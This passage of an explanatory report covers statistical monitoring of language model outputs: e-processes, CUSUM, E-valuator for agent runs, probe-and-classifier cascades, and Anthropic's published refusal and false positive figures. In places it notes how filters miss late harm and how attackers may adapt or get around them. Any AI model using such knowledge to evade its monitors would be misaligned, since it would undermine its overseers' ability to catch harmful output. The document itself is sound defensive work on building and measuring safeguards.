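In the example, the actual false positive rate is about 0.06%, even for responses of unlimited length. It is below 0.1% because the evidence usually jumps past 1,000 instead of landing on it exactly.

Ville's inequality holds even when tokens are not independent, as long as each multiplier has an expected value of at most 1 *given everything that came before*. Multipliers calculated on the assumption of independence usually fail this condition when flags cluster. Suppose the classifier still flags 1% of harmless tokens, but always in runs of five, because one alarming word affects the next few scores. The evidence then passes 1,000 if a run begins within the first 28 tokens, which happens in about 5% of harmless responses, fifty times the limit.

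Some applications can meet the condition exactly. Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, test text for a hidden watermark. A language model leaves this watermark by using secret random numbers to help choose its tokens. In text without the watermark, the number attached to each token is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the text is about. This is known because the watermark's designer chose the numbers. No one has comparable control over the scores a harm classifier gives to harmless text.

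### Harm that comes late

The expected value of the evidence on harmless text stays at 1, but its typical value shrinks rapidly. A few lucky sequences with enormous values keep the average up. A typical harmless passage of 500 tokens has five flags, which leaves the evidence at

5⁵ × (0.95/0.99)⁴⁹⁵ ≈ 0.000004

Five close flags now raise the evidence to only 0.013. Reaching 1,000 takes about 12 flags with hardly any unflagged tokens among them. If 5% of the harmful passage's tokens are flagged, as expected, the filter needs about 180 tokens on average to detect the passage at the start of a response and about 480 after 500 harmless tokens. Each earlier harmless token adds about 0.6 tokens to the delay. A 200-token set of instructions would usually end before the evidence recovered.

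The test behaves this way because it compares the possibility that the response is harmful from its first token with the possibility that it is harmless throughout. Five hundred harmless-looking tokens give strong evidence against the first possibility, but little evidence about whether the response will turn harmful at token 501.

One remedy is to start a separate bet at every token and divide the original dollar among them. The evidence is then

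*w*₁ × (evidence since token 1) + *w*₂ × (evidence since token 2) + …

where the weights add up to 1. This is an error budget for starting points, and the sum is still an e-process, so the limit of 1,000 still guarantees a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. Zhou and colleagues use such a sum to audit AI systems, where an auditor may need many attempts before finding a weakness. It improved detection when the test also learned the failure rate as it went along, but hardly at all when the assumed failure rate was fixed.

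Another remedy is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It restarts the evidence whenever it falls below 1:

*C*ₜ = (multiplier for token *t*) × max(*C*ₜ₋₁, 1)

Harmless text can't lower the evidence, so five close flags are always enough. The table gives the number of close flags needed after harmless passages of different lengths. The weighted sum uses the shares 6/(π² × *j*²) from the error budget as its weights.

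| Harmless tokens before the harm | Single start | Weighted starts | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 500 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 82 | 14 | 5 |

Weighted starts hardly help after 500 tokens but help a great deal after 5,000. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note in *E-detectors* that the detection delay with such weights typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. With a single start, it grows in proportion to that time.

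### What CUSUM gives up

CUSUM is no longer an e-process, because every restart gives the gambler a new dollar. A harmless response will therefore trigger a false alarm if it runs long enough. Shin and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. With a limit of 1/α, the average number of steps before a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least 1/α.

This suits a stream that continues indefinitely. Shin and colleagues apply a test of this kind to a basketball team's results, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons. It suits a chatbot less well, because a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 tokens would let the filter interrupt a large share of ordinary answers.

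The guarantee is very cautious, though. In the example, a CUSUM with a limit of 1,000 raises a false alarm about once every 70,000 harmless tokens, which gives these approximate false positive rates per response:

| Length of response | Single start | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | under 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 tokens | under 0.1% | 7% |
| 50,000 tokens | under 0.1% | 50% |

A developer can raise the limit to compensate. For responses of 1,000 tokens, a limit of about 12,000 lowers the false positive rate to roughly 0.1%, and six flags close together reach that limit anywhere in the response. This trade-off is good if harm often starts late. For a real classifier, the developer can calibrate the limit on the highest CUSUM value in each harmless response, but this brings back the dependence on the mix of response lengths.

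The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure resembles CUSUM, but it adds 1 to the previous evidence, whereas CUSUM replaces low values with 1. Shin and colleagues recommend it over CUSUM when no good sample of harmless data is available, because it has the same guarantee and never flags later than CUSUM at the same limit. According to the review *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), their method gave the first provable control of the average run length for many problems in which the form of the distributions is unknown.

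### CUSUM on language models

*SafeDream* (2026) describes a system that uses CUSUM to detect attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. It converts each turn's risk score to a logit, subtracts the average logit in harmless conversations, and adds up the results:

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + logit of the risk score − harmless average)

According to the paper, the sum should stay near zero in harmless conversations. But subtracting the exact average gives the sum no downward drift, so if the errors are independent, it tends to grow with the square root of the number of turns. This matters little over ten turns but would matter in a filter that checks thousands of tokens. Subtracting a baseline halfway between the harmless and harmful averages would make the sum drift down on harmless text.

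Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, uses that halfway baseline to detect the point within a response where a language model starts making things up. The problem has the same structure as late harm, and theory sets a limit on how fast any method can be:

shortest average delay ≈ log(average run length) / *D*

*D* is the average amount each token after the change adds to the logarithm of the evidence, if the evidence is calculated perfectly. In the example with 1% and 5% flags, *D* is only 0.041, which is why detection takes so many tokens. Itkin estimates a *D* of about 3.5 for hallucinations, based on 33 measurements per token. With that *D* and one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay would be 1.3 tokens.

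Real detectors did much worse than this. The table shows four of them at that false alarm rate, tested on 2,700 responses, 943 of which contained a hallucination.

| Detector | Hallucinations caught | Mean delay when caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score per token | 31% | 30.8 tokens |
| Nonlinear score per token | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
| Recurrent network, threshold | 30% | 13.4 tokens |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

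Itkin attributes about two thirds of the reduction in delay, from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens, to better scores for individual tokens, and about a quarter to accumulating those scores. Even that quarter is uncertain, because the CUSUM in the last row caught the fewest hallucinations and may look fast partly because it missed the slow cases. When each miss was counted as a delay lasting the rest of the response, delays were between 56 and 66 tokens.

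One false alarm per 100 tokens is also far too many for a product. These responses have about 120 tokens, so if false alarms were independent, the detector would interrupt about 70% of the correct ones. Itkin notes that limiting false alarms to 1% of *responses* would require a per-token rate about a hundred times lower, and the detectors would then catch even fewer hallucinations.

### E-valuator

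The multipliers of 5 and 0.96 came from assumed flag rates. With a real classifier, the developer has to learn from data how much each sequence of scores counts as evidence. Sadhuka and colleagues do this in E-valuator, first published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. It monitors AI agents and reasoning models as they work through a task in steps. After each step, a separate model called a verifier estimates the probability that the run will end in a correct answer. E-valuator turns these estimates into a density ratio:

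*M*ₜ = (probability density of the scores so far in runs that fail) / (the same in runs that succeed)

A high value of *M* indicates likely failure. If the two densities are known exactly, *M* is an e-process for successful runs, and on failing runs its logarithm grows faster on average than that of any other e-process. *M* also handles late failures better than the single-start test. The failing runs in the data include some that went wrong late, so the ratio in effect weights the possible starting points by how often they occur.

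Sadhuka and colleagues don't model the densities directly. For each step, they train a logistic regression to predict success from all the scores so far, and convert its prediction *g* into a ratio:

*M*ₜ = (1 − *g*)/*g* × π/(1 − π)

where π is the share of runs that succeed. Suppose 60% of runs succeed, and after three bad scores the regression puts the chance of success at 20%. The ratio is then 4 × 1.5 = 6. Half of the labelled runs train the regressions. The other half set the limit, using the high-confidence method based on each run's maximum.

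They tested E-valuator on six datasets. Three contain maths problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME), and three contain questions on general knowledge, medicine and academic subjects (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). They compared it with four alternatives:

- stopping a run when the verifier's raw estimate of success falls below α
- doing the same after recalibrating the estimates
- setting a threshold on the raw estimates from each run's worst score, with the same high-confidence method
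- using the density ratio with Ville's limit of 1/α, lowered at random at the last step to catch more failures

Here are the published results for HotpotQA with a false alarm limit of 40%. Recall is the share of failing runs that the method stops.

| Method | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate below 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Density ratio, Ville's limit | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| E-valuator | 0.78 | 0.31 |
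| Raw estimate, calibrated threshold | 0.36 | 0.12 |

E-valuator had the highest recall of the methods that kept to the false-alarm limit. Part of its lead over the calibrated threshold arose because that threshold was stricter than the limit required, raising less than a third of the false alarms allowed. The verifier, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote its estimates as text, which may have made them too coarse to allow a threshold closer to the limit.

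The first and last rows apply different thresholds to the same estimates, which allows a rough correction. Choosing between the two thresholds at random for each run could give a recall of about 0.55 at a false alarm rate of 0.31. E-valuator's recall of 0.78 is still 23 points higher, so combining the scores seems to have helped a good deal.

These experiments test whether an answer is correct, and none involves a harmful-content filter. The runs have a handful of steps rather than hundreds of tokens, and a false alarm limit of 40% is 400 times the 0.1% that Anthropic uses for its classifiers.

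### A single threshold does about as well

In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues tested E-valuator on harmful text against a simpler method, a single threshold on the classifier's score, set either by conformal risk control or by a high-confidence bound. Their results favour the simpler method. Their safety score is 1 minus the harm score, so flagging text with a safety score below 0.3 is the same as flagging text with a harm score above 0.7.

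The comparison included two versions of E-valuator, one with Ville's limit and one with a calibrated limit. The single thresholds had the highest recall on FineHarm, using token scores from Li and colleagues' classifier. The calibrated version of E-valuator had the highest recall on red-teaming conversations, using Llama Guard's scores. The single thresholds flagged harmful text earlier on both datasets.

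On red-teaming conversations, the difference in delay may be partly an artefact, because Schirmer and colleagues average delay only over detected cases and the calibrated E-valuator detected more cases. This averaging can't explain the FineHarm result, where the single thresholds detected more cases and flagged them earlier.

The two papers also disagree about timing on MATH, which both used. Sadhuka and colleagues report that with a limit of 30%, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while every alternative took at least 6.8. Schirmer and colleagues found that E-valuator flagged wrong solutions much later than the single thresholds, which did so about halfway through. The papers may measure timing differently. If the average of 5.5 steps counts missed runs at their full length, higher recall alone would lower it. The papers also used different language models and verifiers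 on MATH.

The quality of the scores probably explains much of the disagreement. The verifiers in the E-valuator paper were weak, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.70. When each score is that noisy, combining several should help. Li and colleagues' classifier was trained on FineHarm to judge partial text, and it reads all the earlier text before scoring a token. Its latest score already reflects most of the evidence, so the earlier scores add little.

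Length may also matter, because E-valuator trains a separate regression for every step, each with one more input than the last. The last regression has five inputs in a five-step run but 300 in a 300-token response, and only responses of at least 300 tokens can be used to train the latter. Schirmer and colleagues mention this need for data of every length as a disadvantage. A single threshold requires learning only one number, so it makes better use of a small calibration set. But neither paper varied the verifier, the number of steps and the amount of data separately, so the importance of each is unclear.

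The quality of the scores made more difference than the choice of test. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier for maths solutions with the probabilities that the language model gave to its own tokens, which take no extra computation to obtain. At a false alarm limit of 30%, recall fell from over 90% to around 50%. It fell substantially for all four methods.

### When the evidence is estimated

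Ville's inequality applies to the true density ratio, but a developer has only an estimate. Small errors matter because they multiply over many steps. Suppose the developer in the token example believes the classifier flags 1% of harmless tokens, but the true rate is 2%. The average multiplier is then 1.04 instead of 1. In very long harmless responses, the evidence reaches 1,000 about 14% of the time, not 0.1%.

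Such errors show up in the experiments. The density ratio with Ville's limit slightly exceeded the allowed 40% on HotpotQA, and it also exceeded its allowed rates on MATH, AIME and MMLU-Pro. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, the version with Ville's limit raised too many false alarms on solutions by Mistral, a small open language model, when the allowed rate was 5% or 10%. A safety margin can help. With an allowed rate of 10%, Shihab and colleagues' system stopped too early 12.4% of the time, and 8.3% after they deliberately overestimated the variation in the data.

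Strict limits make the density ratio harder to estimate. If half of the training responses are harmful, a ratio of 1,000 corresponds to an estimated probability of 0.1% that the response is harmless. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred labelled runs were enough for their loose limits, but a few hundred responses are too few to tell whether an estimate of 0.1% should have been 1%. That error would make the evidence seem ten times stronger than it is.

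The calibrated version of E-valuator avoids the problem by not using Ville's limit. It treats the estimated density ratio as an ordinary score that combines step scores, like a running maximum or a moving average. A bad estimate then lowers recall instead of causing more false alarms, but the guarantee again depends on a large calibration set that resembles future responses.

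## Precision in deployment: base rates, costs and second checks

The tests described so far use responses already labelled harmful or harmless. After launch, a filter may check millions of unlabelled responses a day. The provider can count how many responses the filter flags, but not how many of those flags are mistakes or how many harmful responses the filter misses. Providers therefore publish flag rates more often than precision.

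### Why precision is hard to measure

The precision formula requires the base rate, which is very hard to estimate from ordinary traffic. If 1 in 10,000 responses is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones.

Precision depends only on the flagged responses, so reviewers can estimate it from a random sample of flags. If they labelled 500 correctly, they would know the precision to within about 4 percentage points. But correct labelling is difficult, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can ask the same question about growing a virus. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted several cases in which scientists used its Claude models for biology that could help weapons development. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), the company couldn't determine whether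 the research was legitimate. A reviewer who sees only one conversation will often have even less information than the company did.

A provider can avoid this problem by defining harm by content instead of intent. The flag on the vaccine researcher's question then counts as correct, so precision rises even though the filter interrupts the same people.

### What a flag rate implies

The flag rate, which counts right and wrong flags together, is the denominator of the precision formula. It therefore depends on recall, the base rate and the false positive rate. One published number can't determine all three, but it does limit them. When harm is rare, the false positive rate can't be noticeably higher than the flag rate. A filter that flags 0.05% of traffic therefore wrongly flags at most about 0.05% of harmless text. Its precision could be almost anything. The table assumes a flag rate of 0.05%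 and a recall of 90%:

| Base rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.049% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.041% | 18% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

A low flag rate is not evidence of a good filter, since a filter that is switched off flags nothing. Changes in the rate are also ambiguous. The rate falls when a developer fixes false positives, but also when attackers give up or find a way around the filter.

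### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published more of these rates than most developers, but they measure different things.

| System | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | about 44% | Share of traffic refused |
| Improved 2025 method, same broad rules | about 1.74% | False positive rate on real traffic |
| Improved 2025 method, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points | Rise in refusals on 5,000 conversations |
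| Older design, in the 2026 paper | 0.073% | Share of queries refused |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | Share of queries refused |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | Share of queries refused |
| 2026 production system | 0.050% | Share of queries flagged in a shadow deployment |

The prototype's flag rate was so high that, even if 1 in 1,000 requests had been about weapons, at most 0.23% of its refusals would have been correct.

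The fall from 44% to 0.38 percentage points came partly from narrowing the task. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the 0.38-point system covered only chemical ones. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader rules, they got the 1.74% figure. The 0.38-point figure also comes from only 19 conversations, so with sampling error alone, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

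Anthropic compares the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38% and reports an 87% drop. But the table in the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues lists 0.073% for their own version of the older design, which would make the drop about 32%. The difference between 0.38% and 0.073% could be largely a matter of units. If every conversation contained five queries, and each query had an independent 0.076% chance of a refusal, 0.38% of conversations would contain one. The two systems also covered different weapons, so units can't be the full explanation.

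The production system flagged 500 queries per million, a higher refusal rate than the exchange classifier's 380 or the two-stage cascade's 360. But its classifiers need only 3.5% as much computation as the older design's, compared with 27.8% for the two-stage cascade and 150% for the exchange classifier. The systems guarded different Claude models, so differences in what users asked may explain part of the gap in refusal rates.

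In a shadow deployment, a filter scores real traffic and records what it would have flagged, but its verdicts don't affect users. This one ran from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Shadow deployment is a safe way to measure a flag rate, but the rate may change once the filter goes live. People who get a refusal often rephrase the question, which can produce more flags, and attackers start to adapt.

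Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on *harmless* queries, while the paper defines it as a share of all queries. Both definitions give about the same upper limit on false positives, but the difference matters a great deal for precision. The summary's definition counts only false positives, while the paper's also counts any correct refusals, which could be most of the total.

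### How a cascade works

The production system is a cascade of two classifiers. The first is a probe that uses little compute and checks everything, reading Claude's activations while Claude writes. Its threshold is low, so it catches nearly all harmful text along with a lot of harmless text. When its score crosses the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second, more accurate classifier instead of refusing. This second classifier is fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and reads the prompt together with the response.

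The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the probe gives the advice on storing bleach a logit of 2 (a probability of 88%) when the name of the gas appears. The second classifier takes into account the user's question about cleaning and gives the advice −4. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or 33%, so with a threshold of 50% the response continues. The probe might also give the coded poison recipe 2, but the second classifier recognises the code and gives it 3. The final score is 2.45, or 92%, so the system stops the response.

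During the shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Out of a million queries, that is about 55,000 escalations, of which the second stage flagged 500 and cleared the other 99%. If the probe had refused queries on its own at the same threshold, it would have refused 55,000 instead of 500.

A cascade suits a filter that checks at every step. Repeated checks mainly increase false positives, and a false positive in the first stage only uses some extra computation. The final threshold still has to account for repeated checks, since the second classifier may also score an escalated response many times.

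The first stage has to use very little computation because it runs on everything. In the earlier two-stage cascade, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second. It escalated around 10% of traffic and used about 77% of the cascade's computation. The second stage therefore used about 6.4% of the older design's computation. Replacing the first stage with a probe that uses almost no computation and escalates 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% should reduce the total to about 3.5%, which matches the published figure.

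In OpenAI's cascade, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, the first stage checks whether the topic is dangerous, for example whether the text is about biology. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. A topic filter is easier to build and harder to evade with clever wording, but it sends nearly everything a biologist writes to the second stage.

### When a second check improves precision

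Suppose a first stage catches 95% of harmful responses and escalates 5% of harmless ones. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only 0.19% of its escalations are harmful, as in the first section's example. A second stage also catches 95% of harmful responses but flags only 1% of harmless ones. The system stops a response only if both stages flag it.

If the two stages make their errors independently, their rates multiply:

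recall = 0.95 × 0.95 = 90%

false positive rate = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%

Out of a million responses, the first stage escalates 95 harmful ones and about 50,000 harmless ones. The second stage flags about 90 of the harmful responses and about 500 of the harmless ones. Precision rises from 0.19% to 15%, while recall falls from 95% to 90%.

Real classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging a harmless question about nerve agents, so the second stage's false positives are concentrated in the traffic that the first stage escalates. In the next table, only the overlap between the two stages' false positives changes. The second stage always flags 1% of all harmless responses, and the cascade's recall stays at 90%.

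| Second stage's false positives that the first stage also flags | Harmless responses stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 500 | 15% |
| 25% | 2,500 | 3.5% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If the first stage flags every harmless response that the second stage would flag, the cascade stops as many harmless responses as the second stage would on its own. The first stage then saves computation but doesn't improve precision.

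Anthropic's earlier cascade seems to have been close to this case. The exchange classifier alone refused 0.038% of queries, and the cascade refused 0.036%. The cascade's first stage sent only about 10% of traffic to the second. If the two stages' errors on harmless text had been independent, the first stage would have removed about 90% of the second stage's false positives, and the refusal rate should have been far lower unless most refusals were correct. The comparison is rough because the cascade's second stage used a newer model than the exchange classifier did. But it fits how Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold, which was meant to send nearly all known attacks to the second stage.

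When a cascade requires both stages to flag a response, overlapping errors help recall. If both stages miss the same 5% of harmful responses, the cascade still catches 95%. If each misses a different 5%, it catches 90%. The cascade therefore works best when its stages wrongly flag different harmless responses but miss the same harmful ones.

A combined score changes this, because a high score from one classifier can offset a low score from the other. Cunningham and colleagues tested such combinations on their attack exchanges, with all systems set to the same refusal rate. Combining the probe with the small language model stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining two language models helped only modestly. The probe and the language model also ranked the exchanges less similarly than the two language models did, which suggests that the probe detects different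 signs of harm. But this evidence comes from attempted attacks, so it doesn't show that the two classifiers make different mistakes on *harmless* text, which matters most for precision. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the best weights using the test data, which slightly overstates how well the combinations perform.

The combined score makes some overlap unavoidable because the probe has more than half the weight. If the probe gives a harmless response a logit of 8, the second classifier's logit must be below −9.8 to bring the combined score below zero.

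A system can also use two checks and let either one stop the response. Sharma and colleagues' 2025 system worked this way, with one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. On a sample of queries from their red-teaming programme, about 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with only its safety training. The prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Such a system misses less than either classifier alone, but it produces the false positives of both.

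### A cascade with Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade that lets the probe decide more on its own. The system passes prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one, without a second check to correct the probe's confident mistakes. Only prompts with scores in between go to a Gemini model, which decides alone.

The weighted error counts false positives on ordinary traffic most heavily. The selected probe had an error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The cascade's error was lowest when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, and rose when it sent more. Apparently the probe is more reliable than Flash when the probe's score is extreme.

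The error bars are wide and overlap at most of the settings tested. The plotted results also come from trying many thresholds on the test data, which makes the best setting look somewhat better than it is. The evidence for a large saving is therefore stronger than the evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash.

Flash, the larger model, flagged fewer ordinary short prompts than the probe (0.3% against 0.7%) but more harmless questions about cybersecurity (14.09% against 6.71%). The cybersecurity percentages fit a test set of 149 questions, of which Flash wrongly flagged 21 and the probe 10. A second check by Flash could therefore help most users but do little for security professionals.

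### What a flag can trigger

A flag doesn't have to end the response. The system can run a second check, pass the request to a weaker model, ask a person to look, or count the flag towards a review of the user's account. The less harm an action does when the flag is wrong, the lower its threshold can be. An action is worthwhile if the probability that the text is harmful exceeds

cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + benefit of acting rightly)

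Here are some made-up costs, with a benefit of 100 for acting rightly in every case:

| Action | Cost if the text is harmless | Minimum probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Second automatic check | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Answer from a weaker model | 1 | 1% |
| Stopping the response | 5 | 5% |
| Human review | 10 | 9% |
| Suspending the account | 1,000 | 91% |

If 1 in 10,000 queries to the production system were harmful, at most 0.18% of its escalations would be harmful. In this example, that is enough to justify a second check but not a refusal. The final flags, with a precision of about 18%, would justify stopping a response but not suspending an account. Both figures are averages, and text that only just crosses the threshold is less likely to be harmful. The minimum precision needed to justify an action applies to that text too.

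Of these actions, only stopping cuts off a harmful answer partway through, and it has to happen before the harmful information appears. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons filter on 10,000 outputs from attack prompts and cut off each flagged output at the point where the output classifier's score first crossed the threshold. A language model used as a judge classified 117 of the shortened texts as already containing harmful information.

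Human review is too slow to protect a streamed answer, but it can uncover patterns and correct the filter's mistakes. It is feasible only if the flag rate is low. Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges a day and each review takes five minutes. Reviewing 0.05% of them would require about 50 full-time reviewers, while reviewing the 5.5% that the probe escalates would require more than 5,000.

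A provider can wait for several flags before acting against an account. If each harmless exchange has an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, only about 1 in 6,500 harmless users would get three or more flags in 200 exchanges. But a toxicologist whose harmless questions are flagged 2% of the time would have a 76% chance of getting that many. Those flags would reflect the user's profession rather than bad intentions. Someone should therefore read the conversations before the provider acts, though even then the user's purpose may be unclear. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked the scientists because their work could support weapons development, even though it couldn't establish their purpose.

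Users also need to know that a filter has acted, or they can't report its mistakes. In June 2026, Anthropic apologised for its handling of safeguards that restricted the use of Claude Fable 5 to develop other advanced language models. It told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### False positives per user

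A false positive rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but people use these systems repeatedly. Over 200 exchanges with independent errors, the share of harmless users who get at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^200 = 9.5%

An AI agent can work through 200 exchanges in one session, so by the same arithmetic, nearly one session in ten could be interrupted. Interrupting an agent also does more damage, because it can leave a long task half finished.

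The errors are unlikely to be independent, since people tend to ask about the same subjects repeatedly. Suppose 99% of users never trigger the filter, while the other 1% trigger it in 5% of their exchanges. If everyone uses the system equally often, the average false positive rate is still 0.05%. After 200 exchanges, only 1% of users have had a false positive, instead of the 9.5% expected if errors were independent, but each of them has had ten on average. The published rate therefore doesn't show whether the filter makes the product much less useful for a small group.

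That group will mostly be people whose work resembles the content the filter is meant to catch. Kramár and colleagues' probe was nearly ten times as likely to flag a harmless security question as an ordinary prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.05% of exchanges for most users but 0.5% for chemists, 63% of chemists would have at least one false positive in 200 exchanges. But the security questions in the Gemini tests were chosen because they resemble attacks, so the ratio is probably smaller for a security professional's everyday work.

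A provider can give such users a separate filter. If the provider first checks who they are, the base rate among them should be lower than among strangers who ask the same questions, which justifies a higher threshold. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program does this for biologists, with safeguards that are more permissive for their work. But this makes a stolen or fraudulent account more valuable to an attacker.

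### A broad filter or a later release

A developer may accept many false positives, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model on general release. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Its tests had found that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. A narrower filter would have taken weeks or months longer to build, and the broad one let people in other fields use the model in the meantime.

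The system passed flagged requests to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and by August Opus 5, instead of refusing them, so a false positive could lower the quality of the answer without blocking it. But Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests triggered the filter and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

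In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define dangerous biology and retrained the classifier, which reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. If the new classifier still catches everything dangerous that the old one caught, at most about 15% of the old fallbacks were for requests that the new rules define as dangerous. Precision would then have risen by a factor of about 6.7. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content, so recall may have fallen somewhat.

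The remaining false positives are partly intentional. Anthropic describes a safety margin of requests that the filter blocks even though they are very likely harmless. Anthropic also continues to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same work can be used for medicine or weapons. In August, the company acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. These flags are correct under Anthropic's rules, even though a drug developer would call them false positives.

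The alternative is to hold the model back until the safeguards are better. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that Anthropic has delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks and could delay it further if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them, and proposes laws that would require testing and auditing. Auditors with access to flagged conversations could estimate a filter's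 precision directly, but like Anthropic, they would find it hard to judge what a scientist intends.
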